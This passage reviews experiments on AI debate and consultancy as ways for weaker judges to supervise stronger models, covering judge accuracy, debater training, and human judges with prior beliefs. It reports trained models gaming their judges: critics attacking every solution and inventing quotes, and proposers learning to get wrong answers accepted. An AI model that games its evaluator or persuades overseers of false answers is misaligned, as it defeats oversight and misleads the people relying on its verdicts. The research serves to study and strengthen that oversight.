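In this example, judges endorse more than twice as many of the expert's mistakes under consultancy as under debate. Debate is the better choice for a developer who wants to avoid rewarding a model's mistakes, though neither protocol is better for one who wants the most correct verdicts. A judge who accepted every answer would make only 120 errors, fewer than under either protocol, but would endorse all 120 of the expert's mistakes.

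The calculation assumes that the questions are equally difficult whether the consultant is right or wrong. That was roughly true in 2023, because experimenters assigned sides at random. A consultant who chooses a side will make most of its mistakes on hard questions, and may sincerely believe the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this. When the consultant was wrong, judges were less accurate in open consultancy than when experimenters had assigned the side.

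If judges' accuracy with a mistaken consultant fell from 60% to 30%, consultancy's overall accuracy would drop from 85% to 81%, below debate's. Debate's overall accuracy wouldn't change, because that figure already covers easy and hard questions, but judges in debates would probably endorse more than 19 of the expert's mistakes. Judges might also trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them on most questions and hurt them on the rest.

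### Training the judge on debates

A 2024 forum post, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, tested whether a judge needs practice at judging. The researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong answer. They trained each judge on 500 debates with the right answers. The baseline was the same model trained on the same questions and answers without the debates. The judges and debaters could all see the whole question, so they differed only in capability.

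| | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| The same, with the best of four drafts | 75.2% | 79.8% |

On 1,000 questions, both judges gained about six points or slightly more from the best debates. Without this training, GPT-3.5 did worse with debates than the baseline did without them, whichever model was debating. This result supports Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary models are unprepared for judging.

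Only GPT-3.5 needed debaters stronger than itself to gain from debate. GPT-4o mini got most of its gain from debates between copies of itself. GPT-4o gained three points from debates between its own copies, but the post reports that this gain wasn't significant.

The judges trained on GPT-4o's debates, so they may also have learned a narrower skill than evaluating arguments. One commenter suggested that they did worse with weaker debaters because those debates looked unfamiliar. When the researchers trained judges on debaters of mixed ability, the gain disappeared, and the researchers presume that these judges had learned to ignore the debates. Training judges this way also requires questions with known answers. Nobody tested whether a judge trained on MMLU-Pro does better on other kinds of question.

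### When both solutions are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results from a study in which models wrote their own solutions to coding problems and visual puzzles. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's solutions, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. In some debates, two models each defended a solution, and the judge could decide that both were right or both were wrong. In others, one model defended a solution and a second criticised it.

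Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied with it in four and was more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did about as well or better when shown the solutions without any arguments than it did with the best format. Seeing a stronger model's solution helped the judge, but reading the arguments about it did not.

Debate did worst when both solutions were wrong. On the coding tasks, GPT-5-nano rejected both only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think that when two models confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. Experiments that always pair a right answer with a wrong one can't reveal this failure.

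With two solutions, consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the solutions. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy.

Debate beat consultancy only on the visual puzzles, in the setup with one solution and a critic. When the researchers chose the best of four drafts for each speech, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. Debate had no such advantage on the coding tasks.

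Errors in the answer key mattered more than any of this. In the original coding dataset, 171 of 1,140 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. Repairing them raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, so many of the judges' apparent errors had been disagreements with a faulty key.

### One solution and one critic

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported gains from debate. It kept only the format in which one model, the proposer, writes a solution and a critic, another copy of that model, agrees or disagrees with it. Both give their reasons over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution alone.

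Because the critic can agree, this isn't debate in the usual sense. Michael commented that it sounded more like a grader with extra steps, and that scalable oversight needs tests of the adversarial version. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial, and plan to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial formats.

They also changed the metric. Proposers were right on well over half of the problems, so a judge who always agrees gets a respectable accuracy. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1. For the verdict "right", let precision $P$ be the share of those verdicts that are correct, and recall $R$ the share of right solutions that the judge identifies. Then

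$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 score is about 0.76 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of models and tasks. The table shows macro-F1, and the last column shows how many points higher the judge's ordinary accuracy was with debate than with consultancy.

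| Debater and judge | Task | Debate | Critic's first message only | Consultancy | Solution only | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
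| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in the first five rows. But the judge sometimes did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, because the proposer persuaded it to accept wrong solutions. In mathematics, debate gave gpt-oss-20B no advantage over the solution alone, and most of debate's lead over consultancy with Qwen3.5-35B arose because consultancy made the judge worse. Debate did much better than the solution alone in only three of the eight rows.

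Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the May study, judges who read the whole debate and judges who read only the first message gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whenever debate helped. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that one round was enough. A shorter procedure with one solution, one criticism and one verdict would have done as well.

The size of debate's lead over consultancy depended on the judge's prompt. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, debate led by 14.0 points of macro-F1 with the main prompt and by 7.3 with a simpler one. The simpler prompt improved verdicts in consultancy and barely changed those in debate.

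### Is there an ability threshold?

*When does debate help a weak judge?* says that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold. Elasky and colleagues added this claim to an earlier version of the post after feedback that the original summary undersold their results. The May paper more cautiously says that a judge's raw ability doesn't predict where debate helps.

On code, debate helped only the most able of the three judges, Qwen3.5-35B, which could solve 65% of the problems alone. It didn't help gpt-oss-20B, which could solve 59%, or Qwen3-4B, which could solve 52%. But Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the logic problems, had one of the largest gains from debate. Any threshold of ability above which debate helps must therefore depend on the task, and three judges on one task aren't enough to locate it.

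Elasky and colleagues give two more specific conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the May study, both conditions held wherever debate helped and both failed wherever it didn't, so the results can't show which one matters. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate kept checking in nearly every case.

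Even those judges may have mostly followed the critic. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Qwen3.5-35B's recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would account for some of the drop. But in the June post Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's success probably comes from a better critic whose opinion the judge accepts without much scrutiny. The figures on checking don't rule this out. They cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can work through a problem and still defer to the critic.

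The 2024 and 2026 results both suggest that debate is likely to help only if the judge can follow the arguments, which Gemma 7B apparently couldn't, and the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In every 2026 pairing, the judge and critic came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that this kind of debate can't expose.

### Why the results improved during 2026

The change of metric doesn't explain why debate began to help. Michael pointed out that F1 scores favour a judge who gives both verdicts about equally often, which could inflate debate's advantage because consultancy makes judges agree more. Elasky and colleagues calculated that for Qwen3.5-35B on code this effect is about one point of macro-F1, compared with a gap of 14. The five combinations that improved on macro-F1 also improved significantly on ordinary accuracy. But the metric does change the size of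 the gains. For Qwen3.5-35B in mathematics, the lead is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy.

Between February and May, the researchers also used more capable models, harder problems and new prompts, and dropped the debates between two solutions in which judges had done worst. They didn't test these changes separately. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate never significantly beat consultancy when it was the judge, even after a much stronger model replaced the debaters.

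## Debaters trained or optimised to win over a judge

A prompted model argues the same way however often it loses. Training with the judge's verdict as the reward adapts a model to whatever convinces that particular judge, which could be good evidence or arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The 2018 proposal described a training method, so experiments with prompted models test only the models that such training would start from.

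Picking the best of several drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, applies some of the same pressure, but it can only find arguments the model already had a reasonable chance of writing. As Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, reinforcement learning can gradually reach behaviour the original model would almost never have produced.

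### The training loop

Most of these studies use self-play, in which one model learns by arguing both sides. The details vary, but a training step goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a question and writes the speeches for both sides.
2. A judge, usually a different and weaker model, reads the transcript and gives a verdict or a probability.
3. The verdict sets the rewards. If the judge votes eight times and sides with one debater six times, that debater gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25.
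4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded speeches more likely.
5. The updated model debates itself on new questions.

The judge usually stays frozen during training. Researchers use the answer key to measure the results but not to set the rewards, so the training favours true answers only as far as the judge does.

Judge accuracy is the main result when experimenters assign the sides. If the model writes its own answer, researchers can also measure solution accuracy, the share that match the answer key. Solution accuracy matters more for a model that will later answer questions without a debate, and it can rise while judge accuracy falls.

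### Learning to argue about hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) described an early attempt to train Claude with reinforcement learning for one-turn debates on two-answer QuALITY questions. The judge was also trained during the project, by supervised learning on the debaters' arguments, so the debaters were adapting to a changing judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wrote that this earlier training did not significantly increase judge accuracy, and reported the first such increase.

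Arnesen and colleagues first had a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, imitate speeches from 432 earlier debates. Some of the speeches were by Michael and colleagues' human debaters and the rest by Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo. For their judge, Arnesen and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4-Turbo to predict human verdicts from the same two projects. Before this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

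The debater then learned from pairs of its own speeches. On each question, one side wrote two versions of its opening speech. The debate continued separately from each version, and the same side wrote two versions of its next speech in each branch. This produced four transcripts for the judge to score. A speech's reward $r$ was the judge's average confidence in that side across the transcripts that contained it. For two versions of a speech, the target probability of preferring the first was

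$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_1-r_2)}},$$

with $\gamma = 7$ for debate. If one opening leads to confidences of 70% and 50%, and the other leads to 40% in both branches, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 and the target is about 80%. If the rewards differ by only 0.02, the target is about 53%, so the model learns little from near-ties. The usual version of this method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech did better.

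On 433 test questions, the fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version trained only to imitate transcripts won 31%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The reported p-value is below one in a million, which is too small for a difference of about 17 verdicts out of 433, so the test must have counted more than one verdict per question. If it treated verdicts on the same question as independent, the p-value could overstate the certainty of the result.

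Consultants also became more persuasive, winning the judge over about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but judge accuracy didn't improve.

### Double consultancy

To find out which features of debate help, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant ever sees what the other wrote. Averaged over the course of training, judge accuracy was:

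| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case, separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. About four of those points come from the judge hearing a case for each answer, and another three from comparing the cases side by side. At most two come from rebuttals, and some of that may be due to differences in training.

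Arnesen and colleagues tested the effect of training by building separate models for one-turn sessions. In a one-turn debate, neither side can reply, so the judge sees two speeches, each written without knowledge of the other, just as in double consultancy. The only difference is that the consultant was trained to convince a judge who heard nobody else, while the debater was trained to beat a rival speech.

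At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From halfway through training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was significant except in comparisons with the final consultant.

A likely explanation is that an opponent makes low-effort tactics less rewarding. A confident assertion may convince a judge who has nothing to compare it with, but it looks weak next to a speech full of quotes. In the two-turn experiments, the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start of training. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant. The opponent may therefore help mainly by changing what the model learns, even if its rebuttals do little to help the judge.

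### One turn or two

Judges were equally accurate with one turn and two, in both debate and consultancy. But the number of turns seemed to matter as consultants became more persuasive, since judges became more accurate with one turn but not with two.

If this difference is real, comparing average accuracy would miss an effect of the turn structure that appears only during training. The evidence is weak, however, because the one-turn trend wasn't significant for any kind of consultancy (p > 0.15). Repetition could be one cause, though the experiment didn't test this. In two-turn sessions, 98% of what the fully trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, so the extra turn gave the judge almost no new evidence.

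### Better solutions, worse verdicts

The 2026 studies used mathematics problems instead of stories and did not assign answers to the debaters. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is right. Qwen3-30B was both proposer and critic on competition problems. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen3-30B in another. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer without a critic and another with rewards based on the answer key.

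Solution accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than the proposer alone and worse than training on the answer key. With the strong judge, the methods barely differed, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge by attacking every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the version with four speeches, its verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The strong judge's accuracy fell more slowly.

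The proposer could still improve because its reward was relative. For each problem, the researchers ran eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each result:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

Suppose four of the eight solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.65, so a right solution scores 0.25 above average. If a harsh critic pushes these rates down to 30% and 10%, the average falls to 0.20, and a right solution still scores 0.10 above it. The training signal is weaker but still favours right solutions. It disappears only when the judge rejects right and wrong solutions equally often.

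Wells and colleagues blame the protocol, because the critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution and always speaks last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its criticism was baseless, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from debate's lead over the proposer alone, because the plotted results come from one random seed and they had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate.

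### A critic that slows reward hacking

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got a more favourable result with more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to get a high reward without doing the task well.

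The judge was a frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the judge was given only the proposer's solution. In debate, it was also given one criticism, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its solution accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to present wrong answers in ways the judge accepted, and the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and solution accuracy stayed near its peak.

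Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - ra}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\,a(1-a)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of solutions that are right, $a$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share that are both right and accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is about 0.58. If the proposer then learns to make every solution look convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The acceptance rate, which is the proposer's reward, rises from 73% to 96%, but the MCC falls to about 0.20. A developer without an answer key couldn't calculate the MCC and would see only the reward improve.

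Peak solution accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy held up. On tasks without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so nobody knows when to stop training.

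The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their critic also had the last word in the main experiment, so having the last word isn't enough to cause the collapse that Wells and colleagues saw. The two studies differ in their models, problems and training methods, and neither isolates the cause.

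### What changes once debaters train

Extra turns rarely helped in experiments with untrained debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that they can help when debaters are trained, if the judge is weak enough. They weakened a judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to under 50 words. This judge was most reliable when given a solution, a criticism and a rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The accuracy of the solutions followed the same order. With a rebuttal, solutions were nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as they were under the normal judge without one. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

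The speeches were less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotes or errors when arguing to the weakened judge, and the proposer answered with its own persuasion tactics. The extra turn seems to have helped by drawing the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

Training also reduced the influence of the prompt. Critics ended up behaving the same way whether they were told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution, because only a rejection earned them a reward. Even when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Small changes in wording shifted verdicts in the earlier experiments, but incentives seem to matter more after training.

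Comparing two answers side by side helped the judge in double consultancy, but it did not by itself prevent a model from exploiting the judge. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions from the same model and rewarded the one the judge preferred, the model exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two sides must train together. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that needs less computation. They sampled several solutions to each question and several criticisms of each solution, then looked for the solutions and criticisms that would do best before the judge. According to Kenton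 and colleagues, criticism improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic added little. The substitute may have missed problems that develop only during training, when the proposer can find new ways to fool the judge and a frozen critic can't adapt.

Training can also fail completely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on long-context tasks with checkable answers, using prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information.

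### Images and adjustable pressure

It is hard to tell how close a trained language model comes to the best strategy for winning over a judge, but with small images researchers can calculate the best moves. The 2018 digit experiment calculated them against a frozen judge trained on random pixels. It had no consultancy baseline and never trained the judge on pixels an advocate had chosen.

Its 2026 successor added both. The judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways. A consultant names the object in the image and picks all four cells. In debate, an opponent picks two of them. The researchers adjusted the consultant's strength by having it choose at random from the $k$ selections most favourable to its claim. Its claim is

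$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in T_k(c)} J(c \mid m),$$

where $J(c \mid m)$ is the judge's confidence in class $c$ after seeing selection $m$, and $T_k(c)$ contains the $k$ selections that make the judge most confident in $c$.

When $k$ covers every selection, the consultant claims whichever class the judge favours on average, which is equivalent to an ensemble that pools the judge's guesses over all selections. When $k$ is 1, the consultant needs only one misleading selection. For example, if the judge usually recognises a digit as a 7 but one unusual selection of four cells makes it almost certain of a 1, the strongest consultant will claim 1 and show those cells. In debate, the opponent can prevent this by choosing two of the four cells.

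Against a frozen judge, the accuracy of the consultant's claims fell by 3 to 23 percentage points as the consultant's strength increased, depending on the set of images. In debate, accuracy at full strength was between 4 points below and 2 points above the ensemble's. Even at its best setting, debate beat the ensemble by at most 3 points.

The researchers then trained the judge on the cells that advocates chose. On handwritten digits, with the judge also told which digit the advocate claimed, accuracy was 94.4% in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate. When the two sides took turns picking single cells instead of picking two at once, accuracy in debate fell to about 89%, although the judge still saw four cells. The researchers found no clear explanation for this drop.

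The researchers' conclusion that the opponent mostly protects an exploitable judge fits the mathematics results, where the critic mainly slowed the judge's decline. But an ensemble over random views works unusually well for images. A few random lines from a story would rarely answer a question about it, so finding the right evidence could matter much more for stories than for images.

### Putting trained debaters before another judge

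A debater may win over its training judge because it has learned to present better evidence or because it has learned that judge's quirks. Testing it on a judge not used in its training helps to show which it has learned, since better evidence should also persuade other judges, while exploiting one judge's quirks may not. Only Arnesen and colleagues report such a test.

| Study | Judge during training | Test on a different judge |
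|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | GPT-4o, for win rates only |
| Wells and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B, in separate runs | None |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, normal or weakened, in separate runs | None |

Across versions of the debater, win rates before the training judge and before GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tactics that worked mainly on the training judge.

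This is good evidence that the debaters' skill wasn't tied to one model, but it doesn't show that the two judges reached the same verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues didn't report whether training also improved GPT-4o's accuracy. Both judges came from OpenAI, so a tactic could have transferred because they shared a weakness. If both preferred longer arguments, for example, debaters could learn to persuade either judge by writing more, without making either more accurate.

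The other two studies used a separate run for each judge, so the model adapted to that judge from the start, and the results depended on the judge. These runs can't show whether a critic that learned to mislead Llama 3.1 8B would also mislead Qwen3-30B. The image experiment can't show this either, because its advocates work out new moves for every judge.

The answer key measures the gains in solution accuracy directly, so confirming them doesn't require a second judge. We don't yet know how another judge would respond to the trained models' criticisms and rebuttals. Researchers could test this by training one critic with each of two judges, then showing both critics' arguments about the same solutions to both judges. If each critic lowered the accuracy only of the judge it was trained with, it would have learned that judge's quirks. Replacing the judge would offer little protection if each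 critic lowered both judges' accuracy.

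## Judges with prior beliefs, and panels of judges

Judges in the story experiments started with no opinion about the question. A person who supervises an AI system on medicine or law will often start with one, and may also know which answer the system prefers. Three research groups have tested judges like this. All three recorded the judge's answer before and after the session, so their results can show whether a session corrects wrong answers or changes right answers to wrong ones.

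### Contested claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. In each session, a judge called a claim true or false, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, spent three rounds with two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the three rounds, in per cent.

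| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 |

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, although these figures are described in the abstract as improvements in accuracy. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, which widened their gap. The sceptics' 4.7-point gap isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the June 2025 version gives p < 0.01. The published abstract still includes the 15.2 and 4.7 figures. It also adds claims about climate change, which widens the range of debate's overall lead to 4–10%.

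Debate's whole advantage over consultancy with mainstream judges came from those who started with the right answer and kept it. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions under both protocols.

The GPT-4o consultant was much more convincing than the GPT-4 consultant of 2023, whose lies judges usually caught. Rahman and colleagues' session counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of consultancies when GPT-4o defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. When the consultant opposed a judge's first answer, the judge switched to its answer about 60% of the time, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant frequently makes judges resist.

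Judges' general views about COVID-19 were a poor predictor of who would be wrong, since sceptics' initial accuracy was only two to four points lower. Confidence in the first answer is a better guide to how hard a belief is to change. When judges were wrong but at least 70% confident, debate corrected them a third of the time and consultancy 42% of the time, a difference that wasn't significant. So there is little sign here that debate is especially good at correcting firm false beliefs.

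Judges' confidence ratings were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%.

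### Models that play a person

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models, and gave some of the models a persona, a description of a person's demographic background and beliefs about COVID-19. In debates, judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas. In the published abstract, the researchers suggest that judges with personas could help supervise frontier models.

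If a persona judge and the person it imitates judge the same debates, and the persona is right 8.4 percentage points more often, they must disagree on at least 8.4% of the verdicts. They may disagree on far more, since they can be wrong about different claims. These personas may make a model a better judge, but their higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model would decide the way that kind of person would.

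A judge's persona can also influence the advocates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models that could choose a side tended to choose the one that suited the persona, even when they had favoured the other beforehand.

### When the judge knows the AI's answer

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have one about the AI system. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and tested whether they could catch its mistakes. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. This was a form of open consultancy because the model chose its own answers. It was right on 75% of the questions.

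In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer before any contact with the model, GPT-3.5. Half then read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone questioned GPT-3.5 freely and gave a second probability, spending about seven minutes on each question.

The judges' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers (p = 0.007). They resisted the model's mistakes to some extent. On average, a judge who started at 50% would have moved to 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. But the judges ended up right on only 72 of the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong, and in 20 of those conversations the model had switched to the right answer.

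People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that second comparison. Overall, people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved.

The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. It had 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks and gave three probabilities per question:

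1. before seeing the model's answer;
2. after reading an answer and explanation from GPT-4;
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, without using generative AI.

Before giving their second probability, half of the participants also read GPT-4's suggestions for how to check its answer. The suggestions didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-4. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the model's mistakes.

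In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their notes suggest this happened because many took a lack of contradicting evidence as support for the answer. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct after finding nothing that disputed its answer. But a non-expert with 20 minutes will often miss the relevant legal exception or medical fact, whether or not the answer is right.

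Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people who could chat with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly. They may have answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the others. Together they score

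$$40\% + 0.7\times60\% = 82\%$$

without the person noticing a single mistake by the model. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

These experiments used models from 2023 and didn't include debates with rebuttals, so they provide little evidence about how well debate would work. They do show that a usually correct consultant is hard to beat. In the peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which another protocol beat such a consultant.

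### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have only weak beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten for each of ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life, exascale computing and images of black holes. In each pair, the false statement fits a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe that the United States only explored the idea in the 1970s than that it banned supersonic passenger flights.

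No subject experts checked the statements, and some pairs may be less clear-cut than the answer key makes them look. For example, the United States funded the development of a supersonic airliner until 1971, so the debater on the wrong side can cite a true fact.

Each of the 507 participants judged one session. About half began with the true general belief and half with the false one. Claude Opus 4.5 was the advocate in every session, with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the two specific statements before and after the session, and some then discussed the question with others. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

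| Session | Before | After the session | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Only the 16-point rise in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and it probably overstates the effect. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If the group's low starting accuracy was partly bad luck, its accuracy would tend to rise on a second attempt even if the debates didn't help. If all 92 had guessed at random after the debate, there would have been about a 9% chance that 53 or more were right.

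The last two groups in the table also judged debates before their discussions. If we weight all three groups by the sizes that their percentages imply, their combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate, and guessing would be unlikely to explain it.

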